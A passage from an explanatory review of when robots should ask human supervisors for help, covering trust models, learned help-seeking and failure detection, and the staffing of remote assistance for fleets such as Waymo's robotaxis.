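From these data, Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model in which trust is a hidden state, either high or low. On easy tasks, people almost always relied on the robot. On hard tasks, they relied on it 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. The model also estimates how each outcome of a hard task changes trust:

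| Outcome | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 64% |
| Robot fails | 67% | 12% |
| Robot asks for help | 100% | 13% |

Asking for help on a hard task didn't reduce high trust, and it sometimes restored low trust. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people saw the robot as cautious because it avoided a likely failure. By contrast, in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, high trust had an 86% chance of becoming low after people chose to drive the robot themselves. They may have chosen to drive because they were already losing trust, whereas the shelf robot asked for help at random.

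However, the evidence that asking restores trust is weak. The 13% estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. In the model, trust also has a 12% chance of recovering after the robot fails, although failure itself is unlikely to restore trust. The recovery after requests may therefore have had little to do with asking.

The researchers then used a POMDP to plan when the robot should ask for help. The robot keeps an estimate b of the probability that its supervisor's trust is high, and updates it after each task. Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks on easy tasks, and asks on hard ones unless b is above about 0.73.

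We can find the same threshold without planning ahead. If nobody interrupts, an attempt at a hard task is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. The supervisor relies on the robot with probability 0.43 + 0.51b, so trying yields

1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b)

When b is above 0.73, this is more than the 1 point for asking, so the robot asks. That threshold corresponds to a 20% chance that the supervisor will interrupt anyway.

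Suppose the robot's belief b starts at 0.82, the model's estimate for a new supervisor, and the robot fails on a hard task. The failure lowers b to 0.57, and the robot asks for help on the next four hard tasks before trying one again. If asking for help didn't restore trust, a robot following this rule would never try another hard task, because in this model successes on easy tasks don't restore trust either.

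In the second experiment, 20 new participants (18 after exclusions) worked with this trust-aware robot and with one that ignored trust. Each robot attempted 20 easy and 20 hard tasks, in random order. The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because trying a hard task was worth an estimated 1.02 points, based on data from the first experiment, and asking was worth 1 point. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average scores on a trust questionnaire were 50.7 for the trust-aware robot and 44.9 for the other (p = 0.03), compared with 44 before the experiment.

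The scoring favoured the robot that asked for help. The supervisor does the same job after the robot asks as after interrupting it, but only the request earns a point. If both earned 1 point, trying the current task would never score lower than asking for help with it, and asking could help only by raising trust. A better reason to reward requests is that they spare people from watching the robot, but these participants had nothing else to do.

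The 15-point gain is also larger than the model can explain. If the success rates are as stated and interruptions caught failures no better than chance, a robot that nobody interrupted would average about 81 points. The robot that never asked would average about 76 if people interrupted it as often as in the first experiment. They may have interrupted it more often, or luck may have widened the gap. The difference in trust could also have arisen because people saw fewer failures from the robot that asked, since it attempted fewer hard tasks.

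### When the supervisor has other work

In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava added a second task. While supervising the same kind of robot, people had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds per trial. Eleven people completed 60 trials each and rated their trust after every trial.

This time the model treats trust as a number T, which changes after each trial according to

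T_new = 0.92T + b

plus random variation. On hard tasks, b is 0.78 after a success, 0.52 after a request and −0.43 after a failure. After an interruption on any task, it is −0.12. The paper takes the positive value for requests to mean that asking raises trust, but the factor of 0.92 also matters. With b = 0.52, trust moves toward 0.52/0.08 = 6.5. A request would raise a trust level of 5 to 5.12 but lower a level of 8 to 7.88. Asking can therefore repair low trust a little, but a success does more.

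The model also tracks engagement, G, which it infers from how well the person follows the ball. Engagement was slightly higher in most conditions when the robot asked for help, probably because people could finish tracking while the robot waited. On hard tasks, the chance that the supervisor relies on the robot is

P(rely) = S(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)

where S is the same function that OPTIMo uses to turn numbers into probabilities. With trust at 7, the chance of relying on the robot is 87% if engagement is 8 and 67% if it is 5. People who are busy with something else therefore leave the robot alone more often, even if they don't trust it more.

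Before each task, the controller predicts trust and engagement over the next five tasks and finds the plan with the highest expected score. It carries out the first step, then plans again. It never asks for help on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it asks whenever engagement is below 5, because the supervisor is then probably watching the robot and likely to interrupt. At higher engagement, it asks only if trust is low.

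Only five people tested the controller. Their median score was 65.75 with it and 57 with a robot that never asked for help, and total interruptions fell from 23 to 16. The interruption count excludes the robot's requests for help, each of which also made the person take over. Most participants scored higher with the controller, but even if four of the five did, a result at least that good would occur by chance 19% of the time.

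### Learning when to ask

These robots knew which tasks were hard. A robot that is still learning has to work this out for itself, and an influential method for doing so is *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). The method works as follows:

1. The robot learns to imitate a set of human demonstrations.
2. To measure novelty, the software trains several versions of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations. If they disagree about what to do, the situation is probably unfamiliar.
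3. To measure risk, another network estimates the discounted probability, Q, that the robot will reach its goal. Risk is 1 − Q. This catches situations that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg.
4. The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold.
5. It takes back control when its own choice of action is close to the person's and the risk is below a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold prevents control from switching back and forth.
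6. The robot retrains on the person's actions after each attempt.

The supervisor sets a budget, the fraction of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the thresholds for novelty and risk are each set so that only the top 1% of past scores exceed them. Either score can trigger a request, so the total can be nearly double the budget. In the ring-and-peg experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

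After training in simulation, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. But it also received about twice as much human steering per attempt (43.6 steps instead of 20.3), which may explain some of the improvement. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, L is the delay from switching control and I is the length of a takeover. ThriftyDAgger needed fewer but longer takeovers, so by this formula it was less of a burden only if each switch cost more than about 38 steps. Like the earlier break-even formula, this one leaves out the effort of watching, which counts against HG-DAgger.

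In one study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and people matched 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best method, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and people matched 21 pairs. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, even though people watched them the whole time instead of playing the card game.

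Later methods try to make requests more useful or less frequent. In *ASkDAgger*, from 2025, the robot tells the teacher what it plans to do and that it is uncertain, so the teacher can respond to the plan. The threshold for asking can be set with the aim of catching a given share of failures, leaving a given share of successes undisturbed, or reaching a minimum success rate. Jiang and colleagues trained a robot on records of how helpful past takeovers had been, so it asks when help is likely to make a difference. In their user study, this reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices without worsening experts' performance.

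In *Assistron* (2026), the robot arm moves toward an object by itself, then hands over to the person for the delicate contact stage, without predicting whether it would fail. This is simple, but it will lead to needless requests if the robot could have managed the contact alone.

Software could also help the robot first, by clearing up simple misunderstandings before the robot calls a person. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, supervises the robot. When the robot gets stuck, the model rewords the instruction, for example by naming the green-handled peeler that the robot should pick up. The model can normally take over only after two confirmed failures at the same step.

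### Can robots predict their own failures?

Large vision-language-action models particularly need failure detection because they often fail at unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025) found that a model's internal activity looked similar across different tasks when the robot was failing, so it trained a small network to turn this activity into a failure score. On simulated tasks that the detector hadn't trained on, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

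The designers record the scores of successful runs and choose a false-alarm rate, such as 15%. They then set the alarm threshold so that a new successful run has at most a 15% chance of crossing it. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones, which they may not in a new task.

One problem with this training is that SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped the object. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to give failed runs a higher peak score than successful ones, and to raise its scores once the failure begins. On new tasks, its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 in simulation and was 0.91 and 0.97 in two sets of tasks with a real robot arm. These results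 used false-alarm settings of 15–25%. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Both detectors need examples of failure, which can be costly or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks that don't need them. One measures how far the model's internal activity is from anything in its training data. The other compares consecutive plans. The robot plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. If new plans keep contradicting the remaining steps of the old ones, something is probably wrong.

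How well this works depends heavily on the task and the model. Scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across six real tasks and two models, on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the method can miss failures in which the robot acts consistently, such as ignoring an instruction. The Barbados drone's error at the reef may have been this kind of failure. They also say the detector gives no formal guarantee of safety, so it shouldn't be the only protection for people near the robot.

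### When most requests are needless

The real robots in the study by Park and colleagues failed in nearly 40% of runs. The same detector would produce a much larger share of false alarms on a more reliable robot. Suppose that it catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 15% of successful runs:

| Robot's failure rate | Needed requests per 1,000 tasks | Needless requests per 1,000 tasks | Share needed |
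|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| 5% | 45 | 143 | 24% |
| 1% | 9 | 149 | 6% |

In the payoff example, a request is worth answering only if the robot has more than a 13% chance of failing. With the most reliable robot in the table, answering a request yields 6 points, while telling the robot to carry on yields about 8.3. A supervisor could therefore sensibly ignore this robot's requests, but would then miss the nine made when it was going to fail. For its requests to be worth answering, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 6% while still catching 90% of failures.

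The experiments provide little evidence about whether people stop complying. The three detector studies measured whether alarms were correct, not how supervisors responded to them. Hoque and colleagues told participants to stop their card game whenever a robot asked for help, and Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that people took over after every request. The closest evidence is that people in the three-robot study found an older method more frustrating and mentally demanding than ThriftyDAgger. The older method caused 22 takeovers per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and Hoque and colleagues attribute the frustration to the frequent switching. A direct test would vary the number of needless requests, let people ignore requests, and measure how many of the necessary ones they still answered.

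## How many robots can one person supervise, and what do deployed fleets show?

While a robot works without needing help, its supervisor can look after others. In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall developed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can supervise. It uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

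While one robot works alone, the person has time to serve NT/IT others. Adding the first robot gives the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can serve:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. If the person also needs half a minute to work out what each robot is doing, interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 7.

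### Waiting in a queue

One person can serve ten such robots without delay only if the robots need help at perfectly spaced times. Real robots sometimes need help together, and then some of them have to wait. The table shows what happens if neglect and interaction times vary at random around averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute, using a standard queueing model:

| Robots | Average wait for help | Share of time the person is busy | Work done, compared with robots that never wait |
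|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 min | 48% | 4.8 robots |
| 7 | 1.0 min | 64% | 6.4 robots |
| 10 | 2.0 min | 83% | 8.3 robots |
| 15 | 5.3 min | 98% | 9.8 robots |

Adding five robots to a team of ten gains only 1.5 robots' worth of work, and each robot waits more than twice as long. The right number of robots therefore depends on what happens while they wait. A waiting warehouse arm loses working time, but a car waiting in a junction also blocks the traffic behind it.

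Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied people controlling several drones, added waiting time to interaction time in the fan-out formula. With a two-minute wait, our example gives 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 robots instead of ten. This overcorrects for time spent in a queue, because the person is helping another robot while the first one waits. It makes more sense for the other delay they included, when a robot waits because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help.

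Robots wait less time for help when supervisors share them, because neither person sits idle while the other has a backlog. If two people jointly serve 20 robots instead of ten each, the average wait falls from 2.0 to 1.4 minutes.

Fan-out also treats the robots' abilities as fixed, although robots can learn from the help they receive. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied such learning fleets, with several people helping many robots. They proposed a measure called return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance relative to the amount of help it uses. In a simulation with 100 robots, their best rule for assigning people to robots scored up to 8.8 times as high on this measure as the four rules they compared it with. They also ran a physical test with four robot arms and two remote helpers.

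A fleet with a higher return on human help doesn't necessarily complete more work. Suppose one fleet completes 900 tasks with 300 minutes of help, and another completes 800 with 100 minutes. The second completes 8 tasks per minute of help and the first only 3, but a company with 900 orders to fill might still prefer the first.

### Do remote staff advise or drive?

Robotaxis are the largest test of these ideas on public roads. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Most described staff who advise the vehicles but don't drive them. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a driverless Aurora truck signals for help in situations such as an unusual road closure. A specialist offers information or advice, which the truck's software acts on only if it finds a safe way to do so. If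 nobody answers, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

The table combines the companies' letters with figures that Markey's staff published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

| Company | Can remote staff drive? | Transmission delay | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the shoulder tool described below | 150 ms from US centres and 250 ms from abroad (one-way medians) | About 70 on duty for over 3,000 cars |
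| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given | Not given |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | Not given |
| Aurora | No | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | "Relatively small" team |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help.

Tesla's staff can take direct control only after every other option has failed and the car has stopped. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

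The line between advising and driving is disputed. Waymo's staff can influence where a car goes by suggesting a path around an obstacle. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, safety researcher Koopman (2026) accuses the company of using careful wording to avoid the issue. The distinction still matters because it affects how much delay is tolerable. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, so a person steering it remotely with that delay would be reacting to an outdated image. Someone telling a stationary car that a road is closed can tolerate a much longer delay.

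These arrangements differ greatly from Xu's teams. A Waymo agent answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from any car, rather than watching a particular one. The software can also reject the agent's answer, whereas Xu's robots always obeyed.

A model like OPTIMo would be of little use in such a fleet because it needs many observations of one supervisor. Trust could still affect the agents' decisions. May Mobility's staff can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes, and someone who trusts the software too much may approve them without checking. Waymo measures its agents on both speed and correctness, so it has to make sure that they don't make more mistakes by rushing.

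Some other commercial robots depend on people to steer them remotely. Coco launched its pavement delivery robots in Los Angeles with remote pilots. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, it offered to have an employee operate the robot remotely for chores the robot hadn't learned. The fan-out during those chores is one, because the employee can't steer a second robot at the same time. This saves the owner time but doesn't necessarily reduce the total human labour.

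### When the cars all ask at once

The queueing table assumes that robots need help independently of each other, but a single event can make many robots need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company reported in *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

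Waymo at first declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission how many cars had stalled, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the commission, Waymo (2026) gave this account:

- **12 pm:** Some traffic lights were already out, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours.
- **5 pm:** Requests rose well above normal, and response times lengthened. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited.
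- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park its cars or recall them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the state counts as needing outside help. Together, these stops lasted at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to collect it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

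A shared pool of supervisors that works very well on a normal day can fail when one event affects the whole fleet. In an invented example, if 800 cars ask for help at the same moment and each answer takes 10 seconds, 70 people need almost two minutes to answer them all, or almost six minutes if each answer takes 30 seconds.

When remote staff only advise the cars, waiting for a free staff member matters far more than transmission delay, although much of the public argument is about the delay. Markey's office criticises Waymo because messages take 100 milliseconds longer to reach its overseas staff. A round trip to the overseas centres takes about half a second, while the cars that stalled in San Francisco stood still for at least two minutes.

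Some of the burden also fell on San Francisco's emergency services. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had to move its cars by hand. In its own filing, the city reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, as well as long waits for emergency dispatchers.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces requests from cars there. Marking the area seems more useful than hiring a few more agents, because it deals with the cause of the surge. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they can't keep up.

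Cummings, whose work on queues appears above, told Insurance Journal in December 2025 that the outage showed that remote assistance needs regulation. The outage also raised the question of what counts as driverless. Under the usual classification, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without a person's help, while a level 3 car may need someone to take over. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, published the argument that a car is arguably level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver wouldn't.

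### Wrong advice and missing help

Remote staff can also give the wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo says its software can reject unsafe suggestions, but it did not reject this one.

Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because of a similar error. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still on or its stop sign was still out. The software's check on an agent's advice is least useful in situations the software handles badly.

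In other cases, remote help wasn't enough to move the car. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove the car away. The Almanac, a local newspaper in California, describes a highway patrol officer who had to take over another Waymo after a grass fire closed Interstate 280. If a company's staff can't drive its cars remotely, someone at the scene has to do it, and in an emergency the nearest person may be a police officer with other work to do.

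Tesla's ability to drive a stranded car remotely at low speed could help in such cases, but a poor connection or a mistaken operator could then directly cause a collision. The 10 mph limit reduces that risk, but without figures on how often Tesla uses remote driving and with what results, we can't tell whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

### What part did remote staff play in the freeway incidents?

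On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working.

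The DMV cited what the cars did and didn't mention remote staff. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from a recall that followed similar incidents in the spring. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in April in which its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said that in the May events the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

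That explanation suggests why remote staff didn't prevent these entries. Waymo's agents respond only when the software requests help, and software that doesn't recognise a construction zone would not request help with it, however many staff are on duty. The Barbados drone had the same problem at the reef, but its team was watching.

Waymo updated the software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. It also made changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered a construction zone. The recall report doesn't explain what the extra capability was. It was meant for cars already inside a zone and couldn't prevent them from entering, so later entries don't show that it failed.

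Cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo changed the software again on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered a coned-off area three days later. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars.

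The available evidence therefore suggests that the driving software was the main cause. Remote staff may have seen some of these cars after the cars entered the closures, but the public accounts don't establish what the staff saw or did.

### Rules on remote operation

California regulates remote staff mainly through its permits for driverless cars. The DMV's testing rules, first adopted in 2018, require a communication link between the car and a remote operator and cover the operator's training. Since July 2026, state law has required that emergency workers beside a driverless car be able to speak to a remote person. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, collects data on stops of two minutes or more. Markey's office says no federal standards govern remote assistance.

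Germany regulates remote supervision and remote driving separately. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, but who doesn't have to watch it continuously. An ordinance that took effect in December 2025 governs remote driving for a five-year trial period.

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, licensed operators will be responsible for overseeing journeys with nobody in charge on board. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

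### What can company figures show about efficiency?

Waymo's figures from February 2026 give about 43 cars for each agent on duty. If an interaction takes 10 seconds, a fan-out of 43 requires a neglect time of only seven minutes, so the ratio doesn't show that the cars rarely need help.

Waymo's weekly totals allow another estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. In one week, Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles and provided 400,000 paid trips. The agents therefore had at most 10.6 seconds for each mile, or 106 seconds for each trip. If each request took 20 seconds, they could have answered about one every two miles. They may have answered far fewer, since a well-run pool needs spare capacity, but the staffing figures alone don't show how many.

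Even the number of requests would be hard to interpret. Waymo wrote in its letter that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and that cars sometimes send requests when they could confidently proceed. By the previous section's standard, many of these requests are needless. They do little harm on an ordinary day because the car can carry on without an answer, but during the blackout some cars waited for confirmation, so each extra request lengthened the queue. The most informative figure would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the car did. Markey also asked for that figure, and the companies withheld it.

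The ratio of cars to agents also leaves out much of the human work, including that of the people who collect stranded cars and the police officers and firefighters who move them. A California Assembly document quotes a warning that reported incidents are probably a fraction of all unplanned stops, because most reported stops happen late at night, when few people are around to notice, and many people wouldn't think to call the emergency services.

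Waymo reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about how well the whole system performs, including its remote staff, but it doesn't show how much the staff contributed, how hard they worked, or whether the result would hold with half as many of them.

Waymo also says that its cars now make materially fewer requests per mile. If the company published the numbers, this would be good evidence that each agent can serve more cars. But the agents' workload depends on the total number of requests. If requests per mile halve while the fleet and its mileage double, the same agents are as busy as before, and they have twice as many cars to help in a citywide power cut.
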